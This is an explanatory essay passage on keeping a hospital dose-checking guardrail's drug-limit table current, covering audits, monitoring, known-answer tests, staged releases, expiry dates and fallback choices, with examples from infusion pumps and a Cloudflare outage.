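The hospital would do better to check some entries more often than others. *Fresh Enough to Decide* (2026) describes rules for refreshing AI models on connected devices that account for how much an old model affects decisions. In its experiments, these rules cost less overall than a trigger that responded to changes in the model but didn't add them up over time. Nobody seems to have tried the rules on drug tables, but the hospital could apply the idea by checking opioids every week and skin creams twice a year. ONC similarly recommends regular reviews of doses for high-alert medicines, the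 ones most likely to cause serious harm if someone makes a mistake.

A refreshed table has no effect until the checkers load it. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a vein, show how long this can take. Many carry a table of dose limits and warn a nurse who programs a dose outside them. In *Unintended Patient Safety Risks*, Hsu, Delaurentis and colleagues (2019) followed the pumps of three hospitals for two years. The hospitals updated their tables every 28.8 days on average. After each release, it took at least six days for half the pumps to load the new table and at least 15 days for 80% to load it. In every hospital, nurses programmed at least 16% of infusions on pumps that still had old limits. The outdated limits caused false alarms and two missed alerts, one for the sedative propofol and one for potassium chloride.

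Olson and Bouchard (2024) report the same problem in *Optimizing the Smart Pump Drug Library Update Process*. Their medical centre improved its process but still struggled to update every pump on time. The fictional hospital's guardrail runs on a single server, which makes loading much easier, but a backup server could still have an old copy.

### What an audit of 300 entries can show

After each refresh, the hospital can check a random sample against the current leaflets. The chance that a sample of 300 contains no errors is:

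chance of finding none = (1 − error rate)^300

If 1% of the entries were wrong, the auditor would have a 4.9% chance of finding no errors in 300 entries. So if the auditor finds none, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no errors, the limit is roughly three divided by the number of entries checked. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

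After a clean audit, the table of 2,000 entries could therefore still contain up to 18 wrong ones. Any particular wrong entry has only a 15% chance of being in the sample. If a wrong limit for one drug could easily kill someone, the pharmacist should check that limit directly and use sampling for the rest.

The ageing formula can help reveal a careless audit. If nobody has updated the table for six months, a sample of 300 entries should contain about seven stale ones, and the chance of finding none is about one in 3,000. An auditor who finds none has probably compared the table with the old leaflets.

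An auditor who samples rows from the table cannot discover that the pelumide skin patch is missing, however large the sample, because the patch has no row. Finding the omission requires comparing the table with an independent list, such as the products the pharmacy dispensed last month. The comparison would also reveal a changed code, because a product with a new code would seem to have no limit. A list from the supplier of the dose limits would be a poor choice, since a product missing from one of the supplier's files may be missing from the other.

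ONC also suggests regularly reviewing free-text orders, which can reveal new products because doctors may type a medicine's name when they cannot find it in the ordering system. ONC rates the evidence for the broader practice of using structured orders as medium. Its guide does not ask for random audits of dose limits. The calculation is sound for any random sample, but it does not show whether such audits reduce harm to patients.

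### A week without alerts

If ten alerts a week are normal and they occur independently, the chance of a week with none is exp(−10), or about one in 22,000. A monitor that flagged any week without alerts would raise a false alarm about once in 420 years. At Starling, where seven months passed without an alert, such a monitor could have prompted an investigation in the first weeks.

The calculation is wrong if alerts come in clusters. Suppose the ten alerts usually come from two patients, and each patient's nurse asks about the same dose five times. The chance of a week with no such patients is then exp(−2), or 14%, so it would happen about every seven weeks. Counting patients instead of alerts avoids this mistake.

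The total is also of little use for checking single entries. With ten alerts a week across 2,000 entries, each entry averages one alert about every four years. An entry's lack of alerts becomes significant at the 5% level only once about three were expected, because the chance of seeing none is then exp(−3), or about 5%. For an average entry, this would take more than 11 years.

A slow decline can also fail to trigger the alarm, as happened with the amiodarone reminders at the Brigham. Suppose a fault removes 2% of the remaining alerts each week. After a year the guardrail raises only 3.5 a week, but the chance of a week with none is still 3%. Adding up the counts reveals the fault sooner. Over the first 26 weeks, the guardrail would raise about 200 alerts instead of 260. Such a total normally varies by about 16, so a shortfall of 60 is very unlikely to be chance. *Detecting change in comparison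 to peers in NHS prescribing data* uses a more refined version of this method, the cumulative sum chart, and reports that it can detect small changes over time better than standard control charts.

Some direct evidence supports this kind of monitoring. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods, all of which identified the known malfunctions in four hospital alert systems. But known faults are easier to find than unknown ones among hundreds of working rules. More sensitive settings also produce more false alarms, and *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends first choosing an acceptable false alarm rate, then minimising the delay in detecting real changes. The radiology team in *State of the AI* checks its AI tools daily for technical failures and weekly for trends that are hard to see from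 day to day.

### Two test doses for every limit

The hospital can check each entry with two known-answer tests, sending the guardrail one dose at the limit and another just above it. If the limit for pelumide tablets is 40 mg, a dose of 40 mg should pass and one of 41 mg should raise an alert. These tests do not depend on how many alerts real patients set off. The whole table needs 4,000 tests, which a program can run every night.

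The tests have to follow the same path as a real recommendation. If the program sends code 4417 straight to the guardrail, the test will not detect that the pharmacy has changed the code to 9021. The program should look up pelumide in the pharmacy's current catalogue and send the code listed there. The next morning's report would then show a missed alert, even if no nurse had asked about pelumide for months. The same tests would detect the slow decline on the first night that the fault affected a tested entry.

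The tests' expected results must come from the leaflets, not from the table. If a program generates them from the table, a mistyped limit of 400 mg will produce a test that expects 400 mg to pass. A second pharmacist should therefore write at least the tests for dangerous drugs. Even these tests can go out of date, like the saved tests for Amazon's checks, so they cannot replace the refresh.

Known-answer tests have better evidence than most of the other practices. In the 2018 Leapfrog test that Co and colleagues studied, the supplier's table caught every excessive single dose, but hospitals that used it caught an average of 81%, with individual hospitals ranging from none to all. Without the test, a hospital that caught none might have assumed that buying a good table was enough. Co and colleagues also cite research linking the test results to hospitals' performance on other public quality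 measures, although such a link does not prove that testing caused the better performance.

Real mistakes are a good source of further tests. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* turned error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit into test cases, then used them to check the dose limits for infusion pumps before nurses relied on them. The fictional hospital could likewise add a test case whenever the guardrail misses an alert.

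ONC rates the evidence for its advice on testing and monitoring as strong, but that rating covers nine recommendations together, so some may have weaker support than others.

### Releasing a new version

Suppose the regulator lowers the maximum for pelumide tablets from 40 mg to 20 mg. The new limit should go through these steps:

1. A pharmacist enters it with its source, the date of the source and the name of the person responsible.
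2. A second person reviews every difference between the old table and the new one. A monthly update should contain about eight changes, so 400 changes or a block of deleted rows would be a reason to stop.
3. A program runs the regression tests. The pharmacist first changes the expected result for a 30 mg tablet dose from a pass to an alert.
4. The team replays the last four weeks of recommendations through both versions. The old one raised about 40 alerts, and a changed entry should account for any difference.
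5. One of the hospital's 20 wards uses the new version for a few days.
6. The other wards follow, and the team confirms that every server has loaded the same version. It keeps the previous one ready for a rollback.

The trial on one ward would quickly reveal a flood of false alarms but not a loss of alerts. A single ward raises an alert about every two weeks, so there is a 61% chance of seeing none in a week even if nothing is wrong. The replay and the known-answer tests therefore have to detect lost alerts.

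In November 2025 the internet company Cloudflare released a faulty data file without steps like these. The company's bot checker scores how likely each website visit is to come from a program, and it loads a new file of features every few minutes. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate rows and more than doubled its size (Cloudflare, 2025). A normal file listed about 60 features, and the software could hold no more than 200. The newer version of the software crashed, which made many websites unreachable. The older version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked people.

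The first errors appeared at 11:20. Engineers at first suspected an attack, because the system kept recovering and failing again. The program that built the file ran every five minutes, and the system recovered whenever the program happened to use a part of the database without the change and so produced a good file. Most traffic was flowing normally again by 14:30, after engineers restored an earlier file. Comparing each new file with the previous one would have revealed the doubling before the release.

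Cloudflare already released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent data and settings to its whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes a new system that also releases data gradually, watches for problems and rolls back automatically. The company expects this to stop a fault like the November one at an early stage. The argument is convincing, though it comes from the company that built the system.

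For an urgent warning that the old limit is dangerous, the hospital could shorten the ward trial to an hour. It should still keep the review and the automatic tests, which take only minutes, because urgent fixes can also cause failures. A second Cloudflare outage, in December 2025, began with a change that engineers had made to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability.

Hospitals use a similar sequence for pump limits. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a health system where staff file a request, a committee reviews it, and the new table is tested in a training system before release. About 75% of the pumps then receive it within 72 hours. This evidence comes from reports of practice, not controlled trials, and the order of the steps is based mainly on custom and on accidents like Cloudflare's.

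### An owner and an expiry date for each entry

With the new limit, the entry for pelumide tablets could look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Code | 4417 |
| Maximum single dose | 20 mg |
| Source | Manufacturer's leaflet, edition of 1 September 2026 |
| Last checked | 10 September 2026 |
| Owner | Pain-medicine pharmacist, with a named deputy |
| Expires | 9 November 2026 |

The owner has to answer questions about the entry and keep it current. The Oregon Patient Safety Commission's *Ensure Safe Use of Smart Infusion Pumps* advises hospitals to decide which committee or department owns the pump software and oversees requests for new limits, and to set aside resources for upkeep. ONC recommends a governance committee of doctors, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff, as part of a broader practice whose evidence it rates as medium. A committee can settle disputes, but each entry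 also needs one person to watch for new leaflets.

The expiry date is 60 days after the last check. If the team refreshes the table every month, an entry expires only after two refreshes in a row have missed it. The owner should receive a reminder a week or two before the entry expires. A program must confirm that it has downloaded the current edition before it renews the date. Otherwise it may keep renewing the date while fetching the same old edition, as could happen with the closed British sanctions list.

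The practice of giving individual dose limits expiry dates is based on custom and common sense. No study seems to have compared tables with and without expiry dates. Using them also means deciding what the guardrail does when an entry expires. If it deletes the entry, the table loses a limit that is probably still right.

### When a limit is missing or has expired

The guardrail can block the dose, allow it or ask a pharmacist. The expected cost of each choice depends on p, the chance that the dose is too high:

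- allow = p × cost of an overdose
- block = (1 − p) × cost of delaying a safe dose
- ask = cost of asking + p × share of overdoses the pharmacist misses × cost of an overdose

Suppose an overdose costs $20,000 on average, a delay costs $150, and a pharmacist's answer costs $10. Suppose also that pharmacists miss one overdose in ten. The assistant exceeds the true limit once in 100 recommendations, so p is 1% for a product with no entry.

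For an expired entry that nobody has checked for a year, p is much lower if the dose is within the old limit. The chance that the limit has changed is 4.9%, and if half of all changes lower a limit, the chance that it is now lower is 2.4%. When the limit is lower, an assistant that knows the new limit will exceed it only 1% of the time, but one that relies on the same old leaflet might exceed it 30% of the time.

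| Situation | p | Block | Allow | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No entry | 1% | $149 | $200 | $30 |
| Expired entry, assistant knows the new limit | 0.024% | $150 | $5 | $10 |
| Expired entry, assistant uses the old leaflet | 0.73% | $149 | $146 | $25 |

Asking costs the least when an entry is missing. When an entry has expired, the best choice depends on whether the assistant has a newer source than the table. The hospital may not know whether it does, so asking is safer, since it costs only $5 more in the second row and saves $121 in the third. A dose above an expired limit should still raise an alert, because about 95% of year-old limits are still right.

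Different figures could change the best choice. For a drug whose overdoses cost $1 million on average, blocking a dose with no entry would cost $149, compared with $1,010 for asking. In an emergency, where a delay might cost $5,000, blocking would be far worse than allowing. Pharmacists who receive too many questions may also stop reading them carefully. If they missed half the overdoses, asking about a missing entry would cost $110 instead of $30. Putting a price on harm to a patient is crude, but any fixed setting implies some comparison between that harm and other costs.

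The relative harm of blocking and allowing an action also helps to explain why two technical systems handle failed checks in opposite ways. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that manage cloud servers. It refuses any action it cannot finish checking, which is reasonable when the action might delete a database and can usually wait. Cloudflare's bot checker now keeps using the last good file if it cannot read a new one, which the company calls failing stale. If it has no old file, it lets visitors through, because Cloudflare considers unfiltered traffic better than an unreachable website.

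### A stored table or a live lookup

Instead of storing the limits, the guardrail could request the current one from the publisher's server each time. This live lookup has no refresh delay, although the publisher may be late in updating the limit. It need not be slow. He and Yu's guardrail compares each action with the current state of the servers, and the whole check added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. In a simulated test of 10,000 actions, it stopped all 2,500 unsafe ones. But its data came from the organisation's own systems, not from an outside publisher, and somebody still had to keep its stored rules current.

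If a distant server is available 99.9% of the time, about one of the hospital's 1,000 weekly recommendations will get no answer. A stored table that is refreshed monthly has about four stale entries on average, so about two recommendations a week will use one. The numbers are similar, but the guardrail can detect a failed lookup and ask a pharmacist, whereas a stale entry looks the same as a current one. However, failed lookups tend to cluster. At 99.9% availability, the server can be down for almost nine hours a year, possibly all in one night.

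A failed lookup can also weaken a checker without stopping it. During the November outage, Cloudflare's email filter lost access to a source of data on IP address reputation. It kept processing messages but detected spam less accurately. Cloudflare observed no critical effect on customers, but a dose checker that silently skipped a lookup could do much more harm.

For dose limits, the best arrangement is probably a stored copy that the hospital compares with the publisher's table every night. On average, fewer than one in 2,000 entries would change between two comparisons. Live lookups would pick up a change at most a day sooner, which matters for a sanctions list but seldom for a dose limit. They would also put a publisher's mistake into use immediately, before the hospital could review the differences or run the tests. The hospital could still use a live lookup for products missing from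 its table, and ask a pharmacist if the server did not respond.
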